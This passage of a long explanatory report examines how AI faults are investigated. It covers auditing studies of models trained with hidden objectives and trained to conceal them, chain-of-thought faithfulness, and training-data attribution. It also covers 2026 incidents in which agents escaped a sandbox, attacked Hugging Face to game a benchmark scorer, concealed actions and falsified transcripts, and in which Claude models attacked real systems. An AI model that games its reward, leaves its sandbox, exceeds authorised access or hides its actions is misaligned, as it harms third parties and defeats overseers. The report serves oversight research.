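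xAI's account of 8 July is the most precise about times and wording, yet it has less published evidence behind it than the goblin account. Its precision is still useful, because a single antisemitic reply from the wrong day could show that the account was incomplete. OpenAI's statement that several changes "may have played a part" in GPT-4o's flattery is more cautious, and probably more honest about what the company knew in the first week. It is also very hard to prove wrong.

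OpenAI published the most data about its least harmful fault, its models' mentions of goblins. One reason is that a company can count these mentions with a word search, but it needs human or automated judges to measure flattery. Publishing the goblin data also carried much less risk. The flattering model had raised concerns about users' mental health, and a figure for how many people had received dangerous encouragement could have been used in a lawsuit.

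## Experiments in which investigators look for a known cause

OpenAI's account of the goblins and xAI's account of "MechaHitler" may both be right, but nobody has independent knowledge of the true causes to check them against. This also makes the methods behind such accounts hard to judge. Suppose a vendor's engineers investigate twenty faults and find a plausible cause each time. Their postmortems would read much the same whether they were right in all twenty cases or in five.

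Researchers avoid this problem by planting the cause themselves. They train a model to have a habit or aim, give the model to investigators who don't know what it is, and count how many find it. They call the trained model a "model organism", after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

In most of these experiments, the investigators first have to discover the odd behaviour, whereas an operator such as the retailer already knows that its assistant refuses valid refunds and wants to know why.

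### A model with a hidden aim

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes an influential experiment of this kind at Anthropic. The researchers gave a model the aim of pleasing the reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training, and then trained it to conceal that aim. Four teams investigated the model without being told about the aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

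The teams' tools included sparse autoencoders. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and each number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites those numbers as a short list of active "features", many of which respond to a single topic. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. If a feature for flattery is active while the model answers a question about tax, an investigator has a reason to look further.

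Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that played the same game many times. The agent could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data by meaning, so that a search for flattery would also find documents that never use the word. The interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning, but operators have neither for a closed model.

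On its own, the agent won 13% of the time, and it often lost because it fixed on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Some of that gain may come from having more tries, since four independent attempts with a 13% chance each would include at least one success 43% of the time. Pooling also requires picking out the right answer from several confident reports. Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agent, which may have inflated both figures.

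A second agent is closer to what an operator needs, because it starts from a behaviour someone has already described and builds a test for it. Its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs, and most of the failures involved subtle or rare behaviours. A third agent, which held hundreds of probing conversations, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the transcripts it flagged.

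### Fifty-six models to investigate

Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights. The behaviours included flattery, a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and passing off hardcoded test results as solutions to impossible programming problems. For each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents describing a model that had it. They then trained each model, using one of two methods, not to admit the behaviour when asked. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

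The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one extra tool.

| Extra tool | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a second model writing the prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of the answer, with the same help | Black-box | 51.6% |
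| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The agent made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right. This is a generous standard, because a vendor that gave the retailer ten possible causes for the refused refunds would not have explained the refusals.

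The three best tools can work because a model may reveal its training when it isn't answering as an assistant. One of the planted behaviours was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated people from other companies. The agent found the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts on two of the models with this tool, but rarely with chat alone.

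These tools gave no benefit until a second model supplied varied prompts, partly because the agent barely used them. In two-thirds of the runs where raw text completion was available, the agent never tried it. Extra evidence could also do harm, because models pushed towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

White-box tools helped with some models. Sparse autoencoders raised the success rate for one planted behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, from 1 in 16 attempts to 8 in 16, but two of the black-box tools reached 15 in 16 on the same model.

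This doesn't prove that black-box access is enough for operators. "Black-box" here includes removing the chat format and fixing the start of an answer, which many hosted products don't allow. None of the extra tools searched the training data, although such a search had been key to the earlier game. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

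How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered at least as much as which tools the agent had. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and been trained less strongly not to admit it. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned the behaviour from conversations and been trained more strongly not to admit it. On the hardest group, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve extra tools than with chat alone, and the best tool raised its success rate by only 2.1 percentage points.

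### How closely planted causes resemble natural ones

Some planted behaviours are easy to find for reasons that wouldn't apply to a real fault. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models that had learned false facts from invented documents. Asking the models whether they had any "surprising" beliefs often exposed the planted fact, because the training documents had described it as surprising.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Organism Lottery* that the same habit could be easy or hard to find depending on how the model had learned it. They planted three harmless habits in small models: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that each version of a habit appeared about equally often. One tool was an activation oracle, a language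 model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On average, it led to the right answer 41.1% of the time for models that had learned a habit directly from training data, and 16.3% of the time for models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers.

The most realistic method mixed the habit into one stage of the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards. With this method, activation oracles succeeded only 10.8% of the time. Szablewski and colleagues expect habits from earlier stages to be even harder to detect, though they tested only models with about a billion parameters.

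Planting a habit can also make a tool look worse than it is, by damaging the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of the models from the *Lottery* project using the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words. The lens revealed the planted habit better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. So a tool that fails on a damaged model might do better on a commercial product.

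The goblins are a rare example of a natural habit with a published explanation. OpenAI wrote that many small incentives shape a model's behaviour, and that this habit appeared without the sharp drop in a test score that usually points to a specific change. Nobody had designed the training around goblins, so it probably left fewer clues than training on thousands of documents about a single behaviour would. The success rates above are probably higher than investigators would achieve with natural faults.

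Szablewski and colleagues found that their tools generally worked better when they could compare the altered model with the original. They note that many commercial models have no natural counterpart to compare with, but a vendor investigating a faulty update has an advantage because it usually still has the previous version.

### Asking the model for its reasons

The easiest way for an operator to investigate a model's behaviour is to ask the model why it did something. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested when that works. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each model followed a planted rule that used one to four of the facts. A third of the models also learned to explain the rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation based on irrelevant facts, and a third were not trained to explain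 it.

An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with one more piece of evidence, and then predicted the model's decisions in 90 new cases. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Further evidence | Truthful explanations | False explanations | No training in explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reason | 81.8% | 73.1% | 76.4% |
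| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 78.7% | 79.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |

Relevance patching, which requires white-box access, estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the decision. It helped whether or not the model explained itself honestly. The model's stated reason was the best evidence when it was true, but slightly worse than having no evidence when it was false. A simpler white-box method, which measures how sensitive the decision is to small changes in each part of the input, added nearly three percentage points in all three groups. The remaining white-box tools, including the logit lens, gave no reliable benefit. Wang and colleagues give a reason to doubt that result for the logit lens. They retrained 80 of these models in a way that damaged them less, and the logit lens improved most on the models that had regained the most general ability.

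Zhong and colleagues also had an AI research agent try to build a better investigator. The agent tested 78 versions over about 25 hours, for roughly $600, and improved on relevance patching by only one or two percentage points.

An operator can choose the next case, which *Pando* did not allow, and so can test an explanation without having to trust it. If the retailer's assistant says it refused a refund because the receipt was missing, the retailer can resend the request with a receipt. If the assistant still refuses in repeated runs, the missing receipt wasn't the whole reason.

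### Does the written reasoning mention the real cause?

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested whether the thinking that reasoning models write out before they answer accurately reports what caused the answer. They planted the cause in the question instead of the weights, by asking a multiple-choice question first without a hint and then with one. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so an accurate account of the reasoning should mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in this test Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

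Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. One kind claimed that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, and another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. When a hint in the text changed their answer, the models mentioned the hint in 69.7% of cases, with a range from 39.7% to 89.9%. The number of parameters made little difference.

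DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% this time, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge accepted looser acknowledgements, and that the model may have changed. The choice of judge certainly affects the score, since a second method of marking the same responses gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. For the professor hint, the two methods gave 97.3% and 53.9%. These differences are a reason not to treat the original 25% and 39% as fixed properties of those models.

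Chance may also explain some of the apparent omissions. Young asked each question only once without a hint, and a model can give different answers to the same question. When he reordered the options without adding any text, 186 of 5,976 answers moved to the target. If chance moved as many answers when the hint was the model's own supposed earlier choice, it would account for 186 of the 650 switches, and failing to mention the hint in those cases would not be an omission. Excluding them would raise the rate for that hint from 35.5% to about 50%.

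*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises the related possibility that written reasoning is often incomplete rather than misleading. It sampled the reasoning repeatedly and checked whether any sample mentioned the hint. For one small model, at least one of 16 samples mentioned the professor in nearly 90% of cases, but a model that mentioned the hint in only one sample out of eight on average would score about the same. Two other models stayed below 50%, and extra samples made little difference for two other kinds of hint.

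Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, using a rough keyword count. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. He interprets this as the models suppressing the information, though an answer to a multiple-choice question may simply be brief. Either way, an operator that receives only the answer loses most of these clues. A summary of the reasoning might preserve some of them, but Young didn't test summaries.

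Whether a model acknowledges an influence also depends on the kind of influence. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The retailer's instruction to "guard against refund abuse" is an ordinary, legitimate influence, so the model might follow it without mentioning it. A mention of that line in the reasoning would give the retailer a good lead, but the line could be responsible even if the reasoning doesn't mention it, in which case the retailer should remove it and run the requests again.

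### Tracing behaviour to training data

A vendor cannot use any of this to identify which part of the training produced a behaviour. Training-data attribution is an attempt to trace an answer back to the training examples that made it more likely.

Suppose the retailer's vendor wants to know why its model refuses refunds. Each training example has a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how its error would change with each weight. The refusal has a gradient too. If the two gradients point the same way, learning from that example probably made the refusal more likely. The simplest score multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. An influence function also takes account of curvature, H, which describes how sharply the gradient changes as the weights move:

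score = g(refusal) · H⁻¹ g(example)

(Published versions often put a minus sign in front, because they measure the change in the model's error.)

Suppose a model has only two weights, the refusal's gradient is (2, 1), and the curvature is 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second.

| Training example | Gradient | Simple score | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| An article about refund fraud | (3, 0) | 2 × 3 = 6 | 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 |
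| A strict returns policy | (0, 4) | 1 × 4 = 4 | 4 ÷ 1 = 4 |

The simple score puts the article first, while the influence function puts the returns policy first.

Real methods also disagree. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 of them on seven models and five tasks in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activations, similarity of meaning between texts, or shared words. Those that used the same kind of information agreed moderately well in their rankings, but agreement between different kinds was low and varied with the task. The comparison measured agreement, not accuracy, so it can't identify the best method. Because the methods disagree, a vendor could try several and publish the results of the one that points to the most convenient data. An operator or outside investigator should therefore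 ask the vendor to choose its method before seeing the results.

For a model with 70 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10²¹ entries. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) calls exact influence functions intractable for large language models, but describes approximations that compress each gradient heavily and have been used on models of that size. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. A high score is therefore a reason to suspect an example, but the vendor still has to check whether removing it makes a difference.

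### Training again without the suspect data

The most direct check is to retrain the model without the suspect data and see whether the behaviour disappears, but this is very expensive for a large model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per weight for each token of data, so a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. If one chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour, a single run takes 4.4 million chip-hours and costs nearly $9 million. It would take 18 days even with 10,000 chips.

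One run may not be enough, because two training runs can produce somewhat different models even from the same data. Three runs with the suspect data and three without would cost more than $50 million on these assumptions, and the chips could not be used for new products in the meantime. A vendor is unlikely to spend that to settle a refund dispute. Testing examples one by one is even less practical. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* describes attribution by repeated retraining as infeasible even for moderately sized models.

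The experiment takes much less computation if the suspected cause lies in a late stage of training, because the vendor can start from a copy of the model saved just before that stage and repeat only the training that followed. Szablewski and colleagues did something similar with OLMo 2, a small model with public training data. They altered some of the examples and reran one late stage of training.

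OpenAI could in principle test its goblin explanation this way by repeating the later training without the Nerdy reward. It would also have to remove the goblin-filled answers it had reused as training examples, or the behaviour might persist and make a correct explanation look wrong. Testing the explanation for GPT-4o's flattery would take more training runs, because OpenAI had made several changes at once and suspected that the combination had caused it.

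An operator can't repeat any stage of a closed model's training. But it can ask the vendor which stage the vendor blames for the behaviour, whether the vendor still has a copy of the model from before that stage, and whether anyone has retrained that copy without the suspected cause.

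## Outside investigators at OpenAI and Anthropic

An operator who asks whether a vendor kept an earlier copy of a model usually has to trust the answer, while an investigator inside the company can ask to see the files. OpenAI and then Anthropic gave outside investigators access in the summer and autumn of 2026, after the companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems. Most of the investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR published the terms of its access along with its findings.

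### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests how well models can attack software. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. From 8 July, about 1,200 of them used a shared software service as a message board, and some found a way onto the internet. Around 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and got into parts of its live systems between 11 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimated that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

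Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later. Willison quotes its description of the attacker as an "agentic security-research harness" running on an unknown model. According to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face's staff were already reconstructing the attack with the help of open-source models when the two companies first spoke. The staff later published a 23-page report. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's accompanying update consisted of seven bullet points.

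Hugging Face's own logs could show what the agents had done on its servers and when. Wijk and colleagues found the same end date in the agents' transcripts, so the two companies' records match on that point. But Hugging Face couldn't tell from its logs whose agents these were or what they were trying to do, and had to rely on OpenAI for that information.

OpenAI also said in its first statement that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, dates that discovery to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. Both can be true, but the first statement gave no date, so a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught the problem by itself.

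### Two accounts of the motive

In its first statement, OpenAI wrote that the models had broken in "to obtain test solutions" and were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly about "understanding the implementation of the scorer rather than stealing answer keys". ("Motive" here means the aim that best fits what the agents wrote and did.)

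An agent passes an ExploitGym task by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken into the target. Faults in the benchmark made many agents' tasks impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours of starting the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without solving it. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They wanted the scorer to accept their flags anyway, and hoped that Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how it worked.

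They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so these agents could have submitted their answers and passed before the attack began.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day as the investigators' report, partly accepts this finding. It still calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the attack, but adds that many agents kept going for days after finding the correct flag because of what they believed about the scorer. The two claims may describe different agents, because a worked solution would have helped only those with solvable tasks. Impossible tasks appear to have played a large part, since OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever passed.

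The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. If that holds for OpenAI's 898 tasks, at least 269 could not be solved as intended, yet there were only 198 that no model had ever passed. OpenAI's models must then have passed dozens of tasks by unintended routes before July, and OpenAI's scorer had counted these as successes.

The two motives call for different remedies. If the agents were looking for answers, OpenAI could discourage this by keeping answers off the internet. If they were trying to understand the scorer, that would do little, and OpenAI would do better to remove the impossible tasks or let agents report them as impossible without penalty.

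The evidence for the investigators' account is mostly what the agents wrote, and a model's written reasoning can leave out the real cause of its behaviour. But the agents' actions also support the account. From the evening of 9 July until the attack, most activity on the board was about ways to fool the scorer.

A direct test of the investigators' explanation would be to run the same model on the same tasks and tell half of the agents that the scorer checks only the flag. If the explanation is right, those agents should submit their flags and stop. But the investigators couldn't query the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. GPT-5.6 Sol could be tested instead, but it ran only about one in twenty of the agents and might behave differently from the research model.

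### Six days and seven questions

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On 29 July they agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, which had added the last one, and they began work at its offices that evening. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice, for six days in all.

| Agreed question | Short answer |
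|---|---|
| Which models took part? | An unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| What were their instructions? | To solve an ExploitGym task using one specified weakness; later they also received requests from other agents |
| What did they do, and in what order? | A timeline from 26 June to 13 July |
| What was their reasoning? | They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined in to help the group |
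| Did they try to conceal their actions? | Yes, apparently to mislead the scorer and not people |
| Did they collaborate? | Yes, in more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Did the test contribute? | Yes, because impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat |

The investigators spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers. They worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw reasoning, which operators almost never get. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but OpenAI supplied more data several times when they asked. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

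OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except a general description of its scope and terms. The investigators could say whether anything important was missing, and they wrote that nothing was, except what the report noted. Some of the removals it noted still matter. OpenAI limited the quotations from the raw reasoning to thirty, while the private version had more than a hundred, so the published report paraphrases some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some details of how the research model was trained and used, which would help anyone trying to explain the model's behaviour.

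### What the scope left out

The investigators could not examine OpenAI's own investigation, safeguards or planned remedies. OpenAI's technical report describes events that this excluded. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using an earlier version of the message board. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI wrote that the leaders who dealt with an outage a week later were unaware of the board. An outside investigator might have found out whether nobody passed the warning on or the leaders received it but didn't understand it. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responded.

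OpenAI said it chose 26 June as the start of the period because a model first gained administrator access to the shared software that day. The investigators could not confirm this. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI rebuilt the software and wiped the earlier messages.

The end date also excluded the week of 13 to 19 July, when agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator rights over part of it. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, by which time the agents might have been able to alter it. Wijk and colleagues think this is unlikely, but they had no transcripts from that week to check.

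### Choosing the transcripts and reading them

For their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. This search finds agents that joined the attack, but it can miss agents that read the message board and did something else.

The investigators pointed out that this sample was incomplete. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main board during the incident and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some already in the first set. From these, Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of 533 agents active on the board before the attack quickly joined the attack. The same calculation on the first set would have meant very little, because OpenAI had picked those transcripts for signs of the attack.

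They also tested whether the wider set was complete by trying to trace 100 random messages from the board to transcripts. They estimated that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the messages. If missing agents had produced a tenth of the messages, about ten would have appeared in the sample, so they would almost certainly have noticed. However, most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity.

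The extra visits corrected other mistakes. One word that kept appearing in the messages was the name of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments, but until the third visit the investigators thought it referred to a phase of the agents' project.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too long for the three investigators to read. They gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run some of the attackers. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

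The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacker disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as harmless, but the analysis didn't make the deception clear. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it said the first might have exaggerated the problem, because the attacker had approval from the other agents. The investigators saw no sign that the model was lying to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it were.

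Anthropic later found a similar weakness in monitoring software that reads transcripts for signs of dangerous behaviour. In one Anthropic incident, the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the situation as one where nothing real was at stake. A second model from another company would be a useful check, if OpenAI allowed its transcripts to be shared outside the company. The investigators could also insert transcripts with known contents, as in blind audits of models with planted faults, and count how many the software misread.

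Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, and the investigators can't rule out subtler cases that they missed.

### What METR had proposed

On 28 July, the day before the agreement, METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate the behaviour of AI agents after an incident. Six of the seven agreed questions resemble ones in that proposal. The agreement left out three other topics:

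- whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how the company could correct it.

The agreed questions are mostly about what happened, while these three are about the root cause and how far it extends. Answering these three would have taken more than six days, because it would have required records of training and of other incidents, and probably new experiments on the model.

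OpenAI answered the third question itself. In its August account, it reports that during a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat and sent each other unauthorised messages. OpenAI believes the messages began as a side effect of training models to work in teams. One of its researchers had mentioned this possibility to the investigators, but they couldn't pursue it.

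The rising rates are useful evidence that the behaviour developed during training, but they don't identify the cause. Another possibility, given in OpenAI's technical report, is that the research model may have learned to use an earlier message board and unintended internet access, both available during its training, because doing so sometimes earned a reward. OpenAI needs to change the teamwork training if that was responsible, or seal off the environment in which it trains models if the cause was the accidental message board.

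To separate the effects of the teamwork training and the ability to leave messages, OpenAI could repeat the relevant stage of training twice on a smaller model, including only one of the two each time. Its published account describes no such experiment.

### Investigators who have to be invited

OpenAI was under pressure to explain itself. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology as saying the company "should share far more details". An outside investigation was one way to respond, but OpenAI chose the investigators, how long they had and which questions they would examine. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes a wider concern among researchers and evaluators that leading laboratories can influence independent reviews by restricting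 publication and controlling access.

METR is funded by donations and doesn't charge the companies it assesses, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs the companies to give it access. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example, depended on the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

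Wijk and colleagues admit in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They say they still stand by their substantive claims and conclusions. They also argue that bringing in independent researchers early is very valuable, so they want to avoid punishing companies that do it.

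Readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been different. The risk is probably greatest for tone and emphasis, which the investigators edited after OpenAI's feedback, and seems smaller for the counts of agents and messages. The investigators contradicted OpenAI's first account of the motive, which a report written mainly to please the company would have avoided. Their praise for OpenAI's openness deserves a little more caution. An investigator with a legal right of entry wouldn't have to make this trade-off.

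### Anthropic and the misconfigured tests

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling files for METR, Anthropic staff discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Preparing the files for METR therefore made Anthropic's account more complete before METR's own investigation began.

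Anthropic's September assessment explains that one outside partner had built all four tests. Each told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Other laboratories had similar trouble. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* recalls its earlier report of "three breaches, three labs, one vendor" and concludes that the problem lies in the supply of tests more than in the models. (OpenAI's incident was different, because its agents broke out of an environment that it ran itself.)

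An investigator could test the partner explanation by first checking whether the partner's mistake had left the connection open. This would require the partner's configuration history, the network records of the affected runs, and records of the same tests when the connection was closed. It would also help to know whether tests from other sources had leaked. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated tests and training runs, and found no other case as serious. This supports the explanation, but Anthropic ran the search itself, and its first search had missed an incident.

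The second step is to ask whether an open connection was enough to cause the harm. Anthropic ran several models in a simulated copy of one incident. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. If the open connection were the whole explanation, the rates should have been similar. The models always stated that the environment was simulated before they did harm, so the rates on the real internet may be different. Still, the partner's mistake explains how Claude could reach real systems, and differences between models help explain what it did after that.

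Anthropic had also changed its explanation of Claude's role in the incidents. In July it called them closer to operational failures and wrote that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation, admitting that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

It based the new view partly on resampling, which means restarting a model from a point in the transcript, changing the evidence it sees and checking whether its actions change. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. When Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 still attacked at much the same rate and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A belief that it was in a simulation therefore wasn't the main reason for its actions. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised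 that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack. It attacked much less often when it was given clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Wijk and colleagues couldn't run this kind of experiment on OpenAI's research model. Anthropic did run it on its own models, and it chose which changes to make. It published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others could build on its analysis. It also looked for a root cause in training and reported that it couldn't find a single one.

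Anthropic's agreement with METR on these incidents is much broader than OpenAI's was. It lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can agree to extend it. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that METR's November report on Anthropic's research speed is separate from this work. METR seems not to have published its findings on the four incidents by early November, so Anthropic's account of them still lacks an independent check.

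### Six desks at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. The biggest difference from earlier terms is in what the company can remove.

| Arrangement | Time | Access | What the company may remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face incident | Six days in July and August | Selected transcripts, nine researchers and further data on request | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
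| Anthropic, research speed | 12 August to 29 October | Data on training, computing power and unreleased models, plus staff interviews | Any non-public information |
| Anthropic, employee-level access | From October | Company laptops, office space and internal tools | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture |

UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic has given up any right to block publication under the October terms, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. METR is the only evaluator at this level. Evaluators at the lowest of the three levels, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

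Anthropic compared the arrangement to the way regulators station inspectors permanently in large banks. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who thinks the comparison undermines the company's case. He said banks get teams of resident examiners with decades of established procedure, while "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with documents, and wants their number to grow with the models' capabilities. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the access "exactly the type of oversight" people had asked for.

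Krell is probably right about a general audit. Three people answered seven narrow questions at OpenAI, but only by leaving much of the reading to software they didn't fully trust. Six people could investigate a particular incident well and still miss one that nobody had told them about.

### The assessment of 5 November

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out three weeks after that announcement, but METR had begun the work in August under the older terms. Anthropic redacted the report heavily. A table in the report lists the important evidence METR could and could not discuss after the redactions, though some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

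According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The figure was 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores. Anthropic had previously published 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models.

Outsiders could not have made that correction. The blogger thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Wildeford argues that the acceleration is visible only when the unreleased models are counted. Someone who looked only at released models could reasonably see a single jump and otherwise steady progress.

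METR's access also let it discount weak evidence. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, because people had answered quickly and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

Readers have less evidence about the cause of the acceleration. METR attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, but considers that number very uncertain. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to weigh it. thezvi regrets that the removals included METR's analysis of what might slow progress. An outsider could accept every number in the published report and still be unable to check how METR got from the evidence to its explanation.

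Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, wrote that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions", according to ETV Bharat. The published reports partly support this claim. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

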